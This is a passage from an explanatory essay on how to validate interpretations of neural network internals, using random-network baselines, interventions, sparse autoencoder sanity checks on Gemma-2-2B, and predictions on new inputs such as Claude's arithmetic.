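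But the paper also calls this comparison a low bar. Training improved Darade and Thorat's probes, so their readings would have passed the test even though the conclusion that the network passes on the quotient was wrong. The test can also reject a correct reading. Saxe and colleagues showed that random filters respond to particular patterns, so a reading may be true of both the trained and the random network, in which case it does not show what training added.

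The choice of random network also matters. Randomising every weight tests whether training made any difference, and randomising a single layer tests whether that layer made a difference. A partly trained network can show when the structure appeared.

### Intervening on the component

Intervention tests whether the network uses a component, which neither a probe nor a random network can show. Intervention can miss a component that matters if another part of the network takes over when researchers remove that component. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites language models in which this happens. Replacing activations can cause the opposite error by activating a path that the network doesn't normally use.

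Even a successful intervention may not confirm what a component means. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. They tried to edit single facts by changing features, for example making the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it says people speak in Paris. Ordinary autoencoders scored 0.72 on these edits, while autoencoders whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting values scored 0.73.

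Those directions were not entirely random. Korznikov and colleagues required each to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. A direction can meet this requirement and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction learned from the data, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. When the directions were completely fixed, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The intervention therefore distinguished learned directions from random ones, but by less than one might expect, because the rest of the autoencoder could still learn to use random directions.

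### Predicting what happens on new inputs

An interpretation of a feature that fits only the examples that suggested it is probably a coincidence. Anthropic's interpretation of its last-digit feature has much better support, because it also explained a prediction in a list of citations. But descriptions of features in language models with random weights also predicted the features' activity on new passages, so accurate predictions don't show that training produced a feature.

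An autoencoder can also reproduce activations with good overall accuracy while missing most of the features that produced them. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. All four types of autoencoder they tested reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations. Three types found only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common, and the best found 43%.

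New inputs are most useful when rival explanations predict different results for them. The carrying method and Claude's two paths both give 95 for 36 + 59, and they agree on every other sum that the model gets right. The model's mistakes could be more informative, because forgetting to carry the 1 would make an answer 10 too low, whereas a poor estimate could make it 10 too low or 10 too high.
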